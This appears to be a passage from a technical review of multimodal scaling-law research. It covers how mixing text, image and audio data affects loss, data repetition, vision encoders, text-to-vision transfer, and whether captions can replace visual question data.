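Khandelwal and colleagues give each modality its own loss and let the proportions vary. Their 268 runs cover six model sizes and up to 150 billion training tokens. Some runs used a single modality and others combined text, images and audio, usually with text making up at least two-thirds of the tokens. For each modality $m$, the researchers keep the usual formula but replace parameters and tokens with effective amounts:

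$$L_m = E_m + \frac{A_m}{(N_{\text{eff}})^{\alpha_m}} + \frac{B_m}{(D_{\text{eff}})^{\beta_m}}$$

The effective number of parameters allows for other data competing for the same network:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,e^{c_m(1-h_m)}$$

Here $h_m$ is the modality's share of the training tokens. The fitted $c_m$ is −0.46 for text, −0.85 for vision and −1.87 for audio. If images make up 10 percent of the tokens, the model learns them as if it had only 47 percent of its parameters. At the same share, the figure is 66 percent for text and 19 percent for audio.

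The effective number of tokens is

$$D_{\text{eff}} = D_{\text{unique}}\;\phi(r)\;e^{\sum_k v_{k\to m}h_k}$$

where $\phi(r)$ adjusts for repeated data and equals 1 when the model sees everything once. The coefficient $v_{k\to m}$ measures transfer from modality $k$ to modality $m$. It is positive if $k$ makes the data of $m$ go further and negative if it interferes. The fit gives −0.558 for the effect of vision on text and −0.583 for the effect of text on vision.

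Unlike the 2023 law, this one has no constant gain $C$. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that with unlimited text and an unlimited model, images could not further improve text prediction. In their law, other modalities change only how fast loss approaches its floor.

### What 100 billion vision tokens cost

Suppose a developer adds 100 billion vision tokens to 1 trillion text tokens. Vision then makes up one-eleventh of the mixture, and the text has the effect of $10^{12} \times e^{-0.558/11}$, or 950.5 billion, tokens. The vision data therefore offset the effect of 49.5 billion text tokens. Khandelwal and colleagues use a linear approximation and get 50.7 billion. Either way, each vision token offsets about half a text token.

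The effect on loss is small. The text data penalty rises by 1.7 percent, whereas 100 billion more text tokens would have lowered it by 3.2 percent. Having fewer effective parameters raises the size penalty by 1.4 percent. If the reducible text loss were 0.5, about what it was in their largest test model, the two effects together would add roughly 0.008, much less than their law's error of 0.061 in predicting that model's text loss.

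The scarcer modality loses more from mixing. In the same mixture, the 100 billion vision tokens have the effect of only 59 billion. But this figure combines image understanding (predicting a caption from its image) with image generation (predicting an image from its caption). When Khandelwal and colleagues refitted the vision terms separately for caption words and image codes, the coefficient for text's effect was +0.400 for understanding and −0.716 for generation. Alongside a trillion text tokens, the 100 billion vision tokens therefore have the effect of 144 billion for understanding and 52 billion for generation.

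A vision-language model only has to understand images, so +0.400 is the relevant number, but it has two limitations. First, the refit kept the capacity coefficient of −0.85 from the combined data, which removes more than half of the model's effective parameters in this example. The positive coefficient means that text makes image-text data more effective, which may or may not outweigh that loss. Second, the formula makes transfer depend on the proportions of the mixture, not its size. Ten trillion text tokens with one trillion vision tokens get the same 44 percent bonus, and no amount of text can raise the bonus above 49 percent. The experiments did not test that ceiling, which comes from the choice of an exponential in $h_k$.

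### How firmly the runs support the coefficients

The capacity and repetition terms improve the fit. When Khandelwal and colleagues removed the capacity term, the typical error rose by 38 percent, and without the repetition term it rose by 49 percent. Removing all the transfer coefficients left the typical error almost unchanged, although the worst error rose from 2.2 to 2.6 percent. In a mixture of text and images, the same proportions determine both capacity and transfer, so researchers can separate their effects only by how losses vary with model size and token count. Six model sizes are too few to do this well.

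The coefficient for vision's effect on text is correspondingly unstable. Fits to the smallest two, three, four and five model sizes gave −0.04, −0.57, −0.58 and −0.28. Across these fits, the number of text tokens cancelled in the example above would range from 3 billion to 52 billion.

One set of runs comes close to isolating transfer. Text stayed at 100 billion of the 150 billion tokens, which fixes its effective capacity, while the split of the other 50 billion between vision and audio varied. According to the fitted coefficients, effective text data should have risen by about 10 percent as vision fell from 45 to 25 billion tokens, but Khandelwal and colleagues describe the text loss as entirely flat. Although the expected improvement, about 3 percent of the data penalty, may have been too small to see, the result does not support strong interference.

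The law also predicted losses for three runs outside the fit, and eight of its nine predictions were within 2.6 percent of the observed loss. One run was the 12.6-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. The other two started from an 8.3-billion-parameter model already trained on 100 billion text tokens. The first of these continued with 40 billion text tokens and 5 billion each of vision and audio, and the law predicted its text loss to within about 1 percent. The second continued with only 10 billion text tokens and 20 billion each of vision and audio. The law predicted a text loss of 2.60 when the observed loss was 2.78, underestimating the reducible part by about a fifth.

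The formula does not account for the order of training, so it gives the same result whether 110 billion text tokens are spread throughout training or come mostly before the first image. In the run that failed, text loss jumped when the new data was added and did not recover. Developers who add images to a finished text model, as Qwen did up to Qwen3-VL, face this problem, and the formula is least reliable for their models unless they keep plenty of text in the mixture.

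### Repeating images

Developers with too few images can show the model the same ones several times. In the law of Khandelwal and colleagues, $r$ passes over the same data are worth

$$\phi(r) = 1 + R\left(1 - e^{-(r-1)/R}\right)$$

fresh passes. $R$ is the most that repetition can ever add, and the fit puts it at 1.00 for vision and 1.76 for audio. A second pass over images is therefore worth 0.63 of a fresh one, a third 0.23 and a fifth 0.03. Five passes are worth 1.98 fresh ones in total, and endless repetition is worth 2.00.

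Suppose a developer has 5 billion vision tokens. Training on them five times takes as much compute as training once on 25 billion fresh tokens but has the effect of only 9.9 billion. Five times as much fresh data would cut the vision data penalty by 56 percent, while repeating the same data, however many times, can cut it by at most 30 percent. In the raw results, too, five passes over 5 billion tokens at best matched one pass over 15 billion, and the largest models did worse. For the two smallest model sizes, two passes were almost as good as fresh data, probably because those models had too few parameters to use more data well. A single value of $R$ for all sizes does not capture this difference.

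Text seems to tolerate more repetition than images do. Khandelwal and colleagues cite Muennighoff and colleagues' earlier finding that up to four passes over text do little harm. They also cite a September 2026 finding by Jha and colleagues that mixture-of-experts models overfit repeated text sooner than dense models do. The low value of repeated images could therefore come partly from the type of model. Khandelwal and colleagues repeated only images and audio, and only in mixture-of-experts models, so their runs can't separate the effect of the data type from that of the model type.

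Repeating image data can be worthwhile even when the repeated tokens help little, if a developer cares enough about images. Khandelwal and colleagues use their law to plan a 120-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, with 15 trillion text tokens, 1 trillion vision tokens and 500 billion audio tokens available. The best plan uses only 9.7 trillion of the text tokens, but uses the vision data 2.6 times and the audio data 5.3 times. It leaves fresh text unused because the calculation gives equal weight to the reducible losses of all three modalities. The calculation also extrapolates to 100 times as many tokens as the longest run used to fit the law.

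### Whether images slow the learning of text

Wu and colleagues measure the exchange rate in compute. They ask how much total compute a model needs to match a text-only model's text loss when part of its training goes to multimodal data. For each data mixture, they take the lowest text loss reached at each level of compute spent on text tokens (text compute). They then fit curves to these losses, using the same floor and exponent for every mixture and varying only a scale factor. The ratio of two scale factors gives the text compute one mixture needs, relative to another, to reach the same loss.

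Matching the text-only loss took 4.7 percent more total compute with one multimodal token for every ten text tokens, 9.8 percent more with two, and 16.9 percent more with three. Keeping all the text and adding the multimodal tokens on top would have taken 10, 20 and 30 percent more. The models reached the target with less text compute, so the multimodal data helped with text. For a developer who wants only text, the extra compute is still a loss of efficiency, as Wu and colleagues describe it.

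The exchange rate is the text compute saved divided by the multimodal compute used. The table lists it next to the rate implied by Khandelwal and colleagues' transfer term.

| Multimodal tokens per text token | Extra total compute, Wu and colleagues | Text compute needed, relative to text-only | Worth of one unit of multimodal compute, in text | Worth of one vision token in text tokens, Khandelwal and colleagues |
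|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.7% | 95.2% | +0.50 | −0.49 |
| 0.2 | 9.8% | 91.5% | +0.46 | −0.44 |
| 0.3 | 16.9% | 89.9% | +0.37 | −0.40 |

The two rates are nearly the same size with opposite signs, but both amount to small changes in loss. Suppose the reducible text loss is 0.5 and falls by 30 percent with ten times more compute, as in the text laws. In the first row, the benefit found by Wu and colleagues is then about 0.004, and the harm found by Khandelwal and colleagues, including lost capacity, is about 0.008. Changing the random seed can move the loss by about as much. A fit to many runs can detect smaller effects than a single run can, but if the formula fits the data slightly wrong, the error can look like a benefit or harm.

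Scores on text tests also suggest that the effect is small. Wu and colleagues trained models on 250 billion text tokens with up to 75 billion multimodal tokens added, and average accuracy on 16 text benchmarks was about the same for every mixture. The exception was a set of text-only spatial puzzles about mazes and maps. Models that had also trained on images did better on these, and their lead grew with model size.

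### Captions as a source of interference

Tong and colleagues provide evidence on which kinds of multimodal data make a model worse at predicting text. They trained one model on 520 billion text tokens and others on the same text plus about 520 billion multimodal tokens. They report perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. On held-out web text, adding video without any words gave slightly lower perplexity than training on text alone, while adding captioned images from the web gave the highest perplexity of the mixtures tested. On a second collection of text, less like the training data, every multimodal mixture gave somewhat higher perplexity than text alone, but video still raised it the least.

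Their explanation is that captions are written differently from ordinary prose and shift the model's predictions away from it. They tested this by using an embedding model to convert samples of captions and web text to vectors, then measuring the distance between the average vectors. The distance was 0.196 for the original web captions, 0.215 for stock-photo captions and 0.286 for captions rewritten by a model. The two more distant sources raised perplexity more, especially on the second collection. Three sources are weak evidence of a correlation, and video differs from captioned images in other ways besides having no words. Training on the captions without the pictures would test the explanation more directly.

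If the explanation is right, it accounts for part of the conflict in the table. Khandelwal and colleagues' vision data consist of images paired with captions. Wu and colleagues' multimodal data include interleaved documents, whose prose is closer to ordinary text than captions are and can teach the model language directly.

Their models also predict image codes with the same parameters they use for text, while those of Wu and colleagues never predict images. Predicting images cannot be harmful in every design, though, because the models of Tong and colleagues do it too. By default, those models process text and images in separate feed-forward layers, which hold much of a transformer's parameters. In one comparison, replacing shared layers with separate ones lowered text perplexity from 15.9 to 15.1, a 0.05 drop in loss. The change added parameters but no compute per token, and its effect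 was several times larger than those in the table.

Mixture-of-experts models can develop a similar division during training. In a model with 256 experts, Tong and colleagues found that most experts came to handle mainly text, while others handled mainly images or both. Khandelwal and colleagues used 16 experts and found that text and images used them in almost identical proportions. That could explain why text loses capacity to images in their model, although neither team varied the number of experts to test it. More experts also don't guarantee an advantage over text-only training. At $10^{21}$ FLOPs, Tong and colleagues report that the dense multimodal model had a lower perplexity than its text-only counterpart (13.3 versus 13.6), but the mixture-of-experts multimodal model had a higher one (12.3 versus 12.0). Each gap is about 0.02 in loss.

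The studies also disagree about whether text helps image generation. Tong and colleagues trained models on every combination of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 billion text and image tokens, and found that adding text to a fixed number of image tokens consistently improved generation. Khandelwal and colleagues found strong interference, with a coefficient of −0.716. Separate layers would reduce competition, and text may help more when a model predicts vectors from an encoder trained with language than when it predicts exact image codes.

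The most defensible estimate is that an image token has a value close to zero for text loss. Whether it helps or hurts slightly depends on the accompanying words and the design of the network. None of these studies supports adding Qwen's text and vision-language tokens into one total as if they were interchangeable.

### When images and text have to come together

These laws depend on the amount of each modality in the training data, but not on how much of it is paired. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, held the amount of each modality fixed and varied the fraction of examples that contained both. In one task, a model received images of handwritten digits and audio of spoken ones. Part of the answer was the last digit of the sum of one written and one spoken digit, which neither digit alone helps predict. Only paired examples lowered the loss on that part. The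 loss stayed at chance level until training had included about 2,900 different pairs and about 40,000 exposures to them, counting repeats.

The other parts of the answer required only the image or only the sound, and unpaired examples helped there, provided the model had enough pairs to learn to handle both at once. The same held for a small network trained to answer questions about photographs. Adding 124,000 questions without images lowered its loss by 0.92 when it had 128 pairs and by 1.20 when it had about 4,000. A law with separate terms for what each modality provides alone, what both provide and what only the combination provides had an error of 3.2 percent, compared with 10.4 percent for earlier laws extended to include pairing.

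These thresholds come from classification tasks with models of at most 210 million parameters, so they are weak evidence about pretraining on billions of pairs. But the distinction matters when judging the data in Tong and colleagues' experiments, where video without words was the best addition for text prediction, but the model needed image-text pairs to learn to answer questions about images. Even a corpus with billions of pairs can have only a handful that show a particular rare object with its name.

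## How much comes from images and how much from text

Image-text data adds words as well as pictures to a training mixture, so an exchange rate between image and text tokens doesn't show which of the two made the difference. Tong and colleagues suspected that the wording of captions, more than the pictures, made their models worse at predicting ordinary text. Wu, Wu and colleagues, who had measured the exchange rate in compute, separated the two effects in *More Than Seeing* (October 2026). They trained each model twice, once with the images and once with every image blanked out.

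### Blanking out the images

The models covered the same range of sizes as in the team's July study, again had no vision encoder, and trained on 250 billion text tokens and 75 billion multimodal tokens. In the second run of each pair, the researchers replaced the vector for every image patch with one fixed padding vector. The words, their order, the number of positions per image and the compute stayed the same.

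Blanking the images barely changed plain-text loss. At the same model size and compute, the difference ranged from −0.095 to +0.128 percent and averaged −0.006 percent. The best model size for a given compute budget $C$ grew as about $C^{0.65}$ whether or not the images were blanked, and average scores on 15 text benchmarks were close.

This helps explain the earlier exchange rate. In July, at the same ratio of multimodal to text tokens, a unit of multimodal compute was worth 0.37 units of text compute for learning plain text. If a model learns plain text just as well with the images blanked, that benefit came entirely from the words around the images. Since image positions also use multimodal compute, the words must be worth more than 0.37 per unit. The result also fits Tong and colleagues' suspicion about captions. It may not extend to models that also generate images, such as those of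 Khandelwal and colleagues.

Images helped models predict the words in image-text examples, and they helped more as compute grew. Blanking the images raised the loss on those words by 3.35 percent at the smallest compute budget and by 8.09 percent at the largest, which was about 24 times the smallest. Wu and colleagues fitted the gap between the loss with and without images as a power law in multimodal compute, $C^{0.256}$, so ten times more compute multiplies the gap by 1.8. In a joint fit to tokens and parameters, doubling the tokens widens the gap by 23 percent and doubling the parameters widens it by 16 percent.

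Even at the largest budget, a model that has never seen a picture predicts the words of captions and illustrated documents with a loss only 8 percent higher than a multimodal model's. For comparison, ten times more compute lowered loss by 13 percent on captions and 10 percent on interleaved documents in the models of Shukor and colleagues. At this scale, much of the reduction in loss on image-text data comes from knowledge of language. Pictures contribute more as compute grows, but the power law can't hold forever. Extrapolating it to $10^{24}$ FLOPs of multimodal compute gives a gap of 64 percent. If both losses have a floor, the gap has to level off, but we can't tell where from runs that span only a factor of 24 in compute.

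Training on images also seems to have improved performance on spatial puzzles that contain only text. The July models had done better on such puzzles after multimodal training, and the blanked runs tested whether the images were responsible. Across 15 text-only spatial benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 15.4 percent in the smallest model to 44.3 percent in the largest when the models were trained with images, and from 15.1 to 39.9 percent when they were trained without them. Scaling up without images therefore produced roughly six-sevenths of the improvement seen with them.

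The lead from real images varied with model size and task. It was 3.6 points at 128 million parameters, about 1.2 points at 590 and 874 million, and 4.4 points at 3 billion, and there was no lead at one of the six sizes. Averaged over the training of the largest model, the lead was 2.9 points in locating objects, 3.0 in navigation and 5.2 in symbolic planning, all of which require keeping track of where things are. In spatial relations, geometry and physical common sense, it was within 0.6 points of zero.

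One of the planning tasks is to stack blocks into a given arrangement. With 5 to 12 blocks, the largest model solved 64 of 385 problems after training with images and 50 after training without them. Chance could produce a difference of that size, so the evidence for a spatial benefit comes more from the pattern across tasks than from any one task.

### What a pretrained vision encoder is worth

These models had to learn to interpret images from their own training data. Most vision-language models instead start with an encoder already trained on images. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) note in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* that the SigLIP 2 encoder trained on 40 billion image-text samples, which they convert to 10 trillion image tokens. That is more than four times the vision-language token count of Qwen3-VL, which starts from this encoder.

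In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (September 2026), Chen, Ni and colleagues measured how much a visual encoder helps at different scales. They trained two versions of mixture-of-experts models, with up to 2.4 billion active parameters, on equal parts text and multimodal data. One version has a SigLIP 2 encoder with about 400 million parameters, which they kept training along with the decoder. The other passes image patches to the decoder through a small projection. Both use the same number of tokens per image.

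On plain text, the two versions had almost the same loss and the same best split of compute. On multimodal data, the best decoder size (in FLOPs per token), estimated from IsoFLOP profiles, grew as $C^{0.464}$ with the encoder and $C^{0.570}$ without it. Ten times more compute therefore makes the best decoder 2.9 times as large with the encoder and 3.7 times as large without it. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra work the decoder does when it must also learn to represent images.

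At $10^{21}$ FLOPs, the largest budget they tested, a model without an encoder needed about 1.6 times as much compute as one with an encoder to reach the same multimodal loss. But its loss was falling faster. On the fitted curves, ten times as much compute removes 58 percent of the reducible loss without an encoder and 50 percent with one. The curves cross at $6.1 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, with an 80 percent interval from $4.2 \times 10^{21}$ to $1.0 \times 10^{22}$. If developers train on five times the optimal number of tokens, the crossing moves to $1.2 \times 10^{22}$. Both crossings are far below current pretraining budgets. Chen and colleagues estimate that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight multimodal model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took about $10^{25}$ FLOPs to pretrain.

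The interval understates the uncertainty, because it holds only if both curves keep their shape and approach the same floor. The crossing also lies at six times the largest compute budget tested. When the researchers tested their method by using budgets up to $4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs to predict the loss at $10^{21}$, their prediction for the models with an encoder was off by 2.2 percent. They kept the encoder at one size while the decoder grew, so a developer who enlarged both might keep the advantage at larger budgets.

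Their accounting also favours the encoder because it counts only the decoder's compute. If it included the compute used to run and update the encoder during multimodal training, the curves would cross at a smaller budget. The encoder's earlier training is also left out. By the $6ND$ rule, training a network with 400 million parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about $2.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, four times the budget at which the curves cross.

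The fitted curves cross at very different points for different subjects. Encoder-free models were already near parity on science and mathematics material at the largest budget, and were catching up quickly on charts. The curves cross much later for screenshots of software, text in photographs and scans, and captions. A caption can require recognising almost anything, but Chen and colleagues suggest that science problems consist mostly of text, symbols and simple diagrams, so that once a model has recognised these, the rest is language and reasoning.

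Encoder-free models also score lower on benchmarks. At the largest size, the average over 11 benchmarks was 51.2 percent without an encoder and 57.7 percent with one. On illustrated science questions, the largest encoder-free model scored 62.9 percent and its counterpart with an encoder scored 66.1 percent. On chart questions, the gap narrowed from 25 points at 425 million active parameters to 12 points at 2.2 billion.

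Without an encoder, multimodal loss fell slowly at first and then dropped sharply. Only text tokens count towards the loss, so an image patch influences training only if the model uses it to predict a word. Early in training, the patch vectors carry too little information to help, so the model gives them little weight and they improve slowly. In one pair of checkpoints from before and after the drop, image tokens' share of a middle layer's attention (the weight a model gives to each earlier token) rose from 0.22 to 0.65. The best models at every budget in the fit had passed the drop. A smooth curve fitted to shorter runs would not predict it.

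### Parameters reserved for images

Removing a pretrained encoder takes away its earlier training on images, the parameters that only image tokens use, and a stage of processing before images and text are combined. In November 2026, Brown and colleagues varied these three one at a time. They trained dense models with 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters from scratch, on 70 percent text and 30 percent captioned images, and compared them at equal lifetime compute, which includes any compute spent pretraining the encoder. Before testing, they gave every model the same fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training on examples of the desired task, here mostly questions about images.

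An image encoder that started from random values and trained with the rest of the model did as well as encoders pretrained on the same images. Spending 60 percent of the budget on pretraining the encoder made the final model clearly worse. Even when the researchers did not count pretraining toward the budget, more of it raised the encoder's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, from 80.4 to 84.4 percent but did not improve the model's answers to visual questions. These encoders saw only images that the full model also saw, so the result leaves open whether an encoder such as SigLIP 2 helps because it was trained on many other images.

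The reserved parameters mattered a lot. The table shows scores for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained using $2.6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, with 0.4 billion parameters added in different places.

| Where the extra parameters went | Average on visual questions | Questions on text in images and charts |
|---|---|---|
| None added, no encoder | 39.0 | 25.2 |
| Wider layers, shared by text and images | 38.6 | 29.3 |
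| Last eight layers, images only | 35.1 | 23.3 |
| First eight layers, images only | 45.0 | 36.0 |
| Separate encoder trained from scratch | 44.4 | 38.2 |

All rows but the first have about the same total number of parameters, yet their averages differ by up to 10 points. A scaling law with a single $N$ cannot represent this difference. Brown and colleagues estimate, across five model sizes, that a model without image-only parameters needs about three times the compute to match one with an encoder.

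Brown and colleagues' largest budget was $2.9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, well past the crossing that Chen and colleagues predicted, and the encoder-free models still trailed. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Chen and colleagues count only compute spent on multimodal data. At 30 percent of the mixture, that comes to about $9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, which is inside Chen and colleagues' interval and below the crossing they predict for models trained on five times the optimal number of tokens. This later crossing is the fairer comparison, because Brown and colleagues' longest runs went well beyond the usual ratio of tokens to parameters.

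The handicap shrinks with compute in one study but stays at about threefold across model sizes in the other. Model type could explain the difference. In Chen and colleagues' mixture-of-experts models, image tokens became more concentrated on particular experts when there was no encoder, which would set some parameters aside for vision without anyone designing it. A dense model can't do this. Developers haven't settled whether to use an encoder either. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling without one, then gave its successor, Inkling 2 Small, an encoder with 292 million parameters.

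Brown and colleagues also suggest why Shukor and colleagues had earlier found that models without an encoder matched or slightly beat those with one. Shukor and colleagues may have set the encoder's learning rate too low, and they judged models by a loss averaged over plain text, interleaved documents and captions. In Brown and colleagues' runs, a similar average hid a deficit that was clear in both caption loss and answers to visual questions.

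### How text training improves visual scores

Adding text to a model's training data can raise its scores on visual questions even when the amount of image data stays the same. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports experiments on models with 2.3 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 50 billion vision tokens and between zero and 200 billion text tokens. After the models received the same fine-tuning on visual questions, their scores in all four groups of tests rose with each increase in text.

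A second set of runs kept the total at 1 trillion tokens, so runs with more text had fewer images. The remaining tokens were split equally between captioning images and generating them. In other experiments in the same study, training on image generation had little effect on visual understanding.

| Text tokens | Captioning tokens | Average on visual questions | General questions | Questions on text in images and charts |
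|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100B | 450B | 32.7 | 37.9 | 22.9 |
| 300B | 350B | 35.0 | 43.1 | 24.9 |
| 500B | 250B | 37.0 | 47.2 | 25.4 |
| 700B | 150B | 38.1 | 48.1 | 25.2 |
| 900B | 50B | 35.8 | 43.7 | 21.4 |

The model in the last row had one-ninth of the captioning data of the model in the first row and still scored 3 points higher. The average score peaked at roughly 70 percent text. The exact position is uncertain because neighbouring mixtures in the full set of runs differ by a point or more with no clear pattern. These results agree in direction with Khandelwal and colleagues' estimate that text helps models learn more from the same amount of image-understanding data.

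Part of the effect may have little to do with vision. A model trained on only 100 billion tokens of text may misunderstand a question or phrase its answer badly, even if it processes the image well. Most of the models also used a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder, so they did not have to learn basic perception. The researchers report the same trends for models that start from raw pixels, so the encoder probably doesn't explain everything. As the share of text rose from 10 to 70 percent, scores for reading text and charts improved least, by 2.3 points compared with 10.2 for general questions.

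Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, asked which kinds of text help. They trained language models on text alone, then connected each to a vision encoder and trained every combined model on the same captions and visual questions. Any difference in visual scores therefore came from the text or the size of the language model. Scores generally rose with model size, from 340 million to 13 billion parameters, and with the amount of web text, up to 100 billion tokens. Scores for reading text and charts in images depended much more on model size than on the amount of text.

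In a series of models with 3 billion parameters, raising the share of reasoning text (code, mathematics and science) improved visual scores until that share reached about 75 percent. Text describing how things look also helped, but only when it was a small share of the mixture. The best mixture had about 60 percent reasoning text and 15 percent visual description. These gains are modest. In a larger test with 7 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, a mixture chosen with vision in mind scored 38.6 on visual questions, compared with 37.3 for one chosen for language alone.

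Han and colleagues conclude that training on text prepares a model for visual reasoning and visual perception in fairly separate ways. More reasoning text improved performance on tasks that involve reasoning about an image by almost the same amount with each of three encoders. On tasks that mainly require seeing accurately, the results varied by encoder. Removing perception examples from fine-tuning also hurt those tasks most. Chen and colleagues found the same division by subject, with science material depending mostly on language and captions on what the model can see.

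The transfer of reasoning was limited in absolute terms. Han and colleagues asked the models to explain their answers to visual questions and had another language model judge the explanations. As the share of text involving reasoning about code rose from zero to 100 percent, the share of explanations judged sound rose from 4.5 to 9.5 percent, while the average explanation became more than six times as long. Much of what these small models learned may have been a habit of writing out steps.

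### When the images arrive

Even though text helps so much, adding images early seems to work better than finishing the language model first when the amount of training is fixed. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* describes runs of 1 trillion tokens that began with up to 800 billion tokens of text alone, and most visual scores fell steadily as this phase grew longer. A longer text-only phase also left room for fewer images, so these runs don't isolate the effect of timing. Brown and colleagues kept the number of image-text examples fixed and still found that starting with text alone for 25 to 75 percent of training clearly lowered visual scores. They cite the Kimi K2.5 report among earlier work that found an advantage in adding images before text-only training ends.

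One possible reason is that a model already good at language can lower its loss without using the image much. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, the researchers took models trained on between zero and 800 billion text tokens and trained each on another 200 billion tokens, half text and half vision. The more text a model had been trained on beforehand, the less attention it gave to image tokens and the weaker the activity in its image-specific layers, which the researchers call "vision laziness". This could explain why a model with strong language skills still makes basic mistakes about what is in a picture, though the measurements show only that the two are correlated.

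The effect of extra text on visual scores thus depends on how a developer adds it. Mixing in more text with the images from the start of training raised scores up to a point, but training on extra text before the images, within a fixed budget, lowered them. However, a developer who starts from a finished language model doesn't have to repeat its earlier training, and may be unable to train a new model from scratch on trillions of tokens.

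### A scaling law for fine-tuned language models

That common case, a language model that learns about images only at a late stage, needs a formula with a place for the earlier text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Law for Multimodal Large Language Model Supervised Fine-Tuning*, proposed one for accuracy on visual benchmarks, which amounts to

$$P = P_{\max} - \frac{b}{N^{\alpha}} - \frac{c}{D_{\text{text}}^{\beta}} - \frac{e}{D_{\text{ft}}^{\gamma}}$$

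$P$ is average accuracy, $D_{\text{text}}$ is the number of tokens used to train the language model before any images were added, and $D_{\text{ft}}$ is the number of tokens in multimodal fine-tuning. All other symbols except $N$ are fitted constants. Tests of the formulas covered 60 models with 50 million to 8 billion parameters and used scores from 1,560 checkpoints.

Developers often do not know how much text a downloaded model was trained on. For them, Zhang and colleagues replaced the text term with the model's own score on text benchmarks, $P_{\text{base}}$:

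$$P = F\,P_{\text{base}} - \frac{g}{N^{\delta}} - \frac{h}{D_{\text{ft}}^{\zeta}}$$

In this fit, the text score had the strongest influence on visual accuracy, followed by the amount of fine-tuning data. Among the text benchmarks, the common-sense ones carried the most weight. Once the text score was in the formula, the number of parameters made almost no difference, which suggests that larger models did better on images mainly because they were better language models. The text score had a similar weight in a fit to a second set of models, built from Qwen2.5 language models with a different encoder and different fine-tuning data.

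The form of these laws is more useful than their coefficients. The coefficients printed for the first formula do not reproduce the accuracies in the paper's plots, and the prose and the table give different values for the second. The first formula also adds its terms, so a given increase in text brings the same gain however many image examples the model was trained on. That can't be right at the extreme, because a language model with no training on images can't use an image, no matter how much text it was trained on.

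### What a count of multimodal tokens leaves out

The Qwen models show how much omitting the language model's text training could change a scaling law's predictions. From Qwen2.5-VL to Qwen3-VL, the number of vision-language tokens fell while the amount of text used to train the language model doubled. For the same design, a law that counts only multimodal tokens would predict a weaker model. If the law also counts the earlier text, it can predict a stronger model without assuming that the images became more informative.

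It is unknown how much of Qwen3-VL's improvement came from its language model. The controlled experiments on text and vision stop at around 1 trillion text tokens, and the benefit of going from 18 to 36 trillion could be much smaller than the benefits they measured. The later text also differs in kind. Han and colleagues' results imply that doubling the text by adding code and mathematics would improve visual reasoning more than doubling it by adding descriptions, a difference that token counts don't reflect.

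If text models keep improving at science and mathematics, vision-language models built on them should improve at illustrated problems in those subjects, even with little new image data. Progress in reading small print, operating software from screenshots or describing unfamiliar objects depends more on the images in training and on the parameters available to process them. Forecasts that assume these tasks will improve as fast as text models do are likely to be too optimistic.

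## Knowledge in the training data

If equal numbers of tokens can teach a model very different amounts, some other property of the data must matter, and Zou and colleagues argue that for image-text data it is knowledge. Text models improve as their training text grows and knowledge accumulates in it. Zou and colleagues propose that multimodal models follow a "related but distinct principle", by which performance depends more on how much knowledge the data covers than on how many kinds of task it includes. Developers commonly add visual question answering (VQA) data, hoping that practice with questions will improve a model's reasoning about images, but Zou and colleagues regard most such questions as captions in another format.

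A language model reads the text of a training sample $x$ and makes a list, $K(x)$, of the distinct objects, attributes, relations, events and facts in it. The sample's knowledge density is the length of that list, $|K(x)|$. Two experiments then test the thesis. One changes the task format and is meant to keep the content the same, while the other adds content.

### Replacing questions with captions

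In their first experiment, Zou and colleagues trained three versions of a model with about 3 billion parameters, each on about 100 billion tokens. The baseline mixture was 28 percent captions, 17 percent VQA, 40 percent plain text and 15 percent other multimodal tasks. The second version replaced the VQA data with captions that a model wrote for the same images. The third replaced it with 5 to 15 questions and answers per image, which a model wrote using only such captions.

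On average across nine public visual benchmarks, the baseline scored 60.2, the captions-only version 59.7 and the version with rebuilt questions 60.5. Averages on text benchmarks also stayed within a point of the baseline. These differences are smaller than one would expect if VQA data were essential at this stage of training.

The captions-only model's entire deficit comes from MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test of visual understanding, on which it scored 70.0 to the baseline's 75.1. On the other eight benchmarks together, it scored very slightly higher than the baseline. Rebuilt questions raised its MMBench score to 73.7, so the model seems to need some practice with questions for this test, but captions can supply their content. This supports the claim about content but shows that format has some effect.

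The team also used ten in-house tests of practical tasks at vivo, the phone maker whose AI lab led the study. The baseline and captions-only versions averaged 40.3 and 40.4, but large changes on individual tests cancelled out, with a gain of 7 points in extracting information and a loss of 5 on one of two screen-understanding tests. Rebuilt questions lowered the average to 38.9 and the score on the same screen test by 10 points. One possible reason is that Zou and colleagues generated the data with prompts that left out parts of the screen a model needs to know about to operate software. For screenshots, both the caption prompt and the question prompt exclude menus and navigation bars, and the question prompt also excludes several kinds of buttons and icons.

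### What captions leave out, and what they bring in

Zou and colleagues conclude that captions contain most of the information that visual questions require. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *CaptionQA*. They wrote 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 photographs, documents, shopping pages and robotics scenes, and removed questions that a text-only model could answer without the image. They then compared how well vision-language models answered from the image with how well a text-only model answered from captions those models wrote.

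Even with captions from the strongest proprietary models, accuracy was 9 to 16 points lower than with the images. For open models the gap was 11 to 32 points, and it exceeded 40 in robotics scenes. About fifty questions per image is a severe test, and typical VQA data requires much less. But the result means that a caption can omit what a particular task needs. The Shiba Inu caption, for example, would not help with a question about what is behind the dog.

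Captions written by a model can also bring in knowledge from VQA data. The captioning model is usually a vision-language model that was itself trained on visual questions, which may have taught it what is worth mentioning. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is designed to produce this transfer. It rewards a captioner for each question about an image that a text-only model answers correctly from the caption. Training other models on the resulting captions improved their performance. A model trained on such captions benefits from the visual questions used to train the captioner, even if its own training mixture contains no VQA data.

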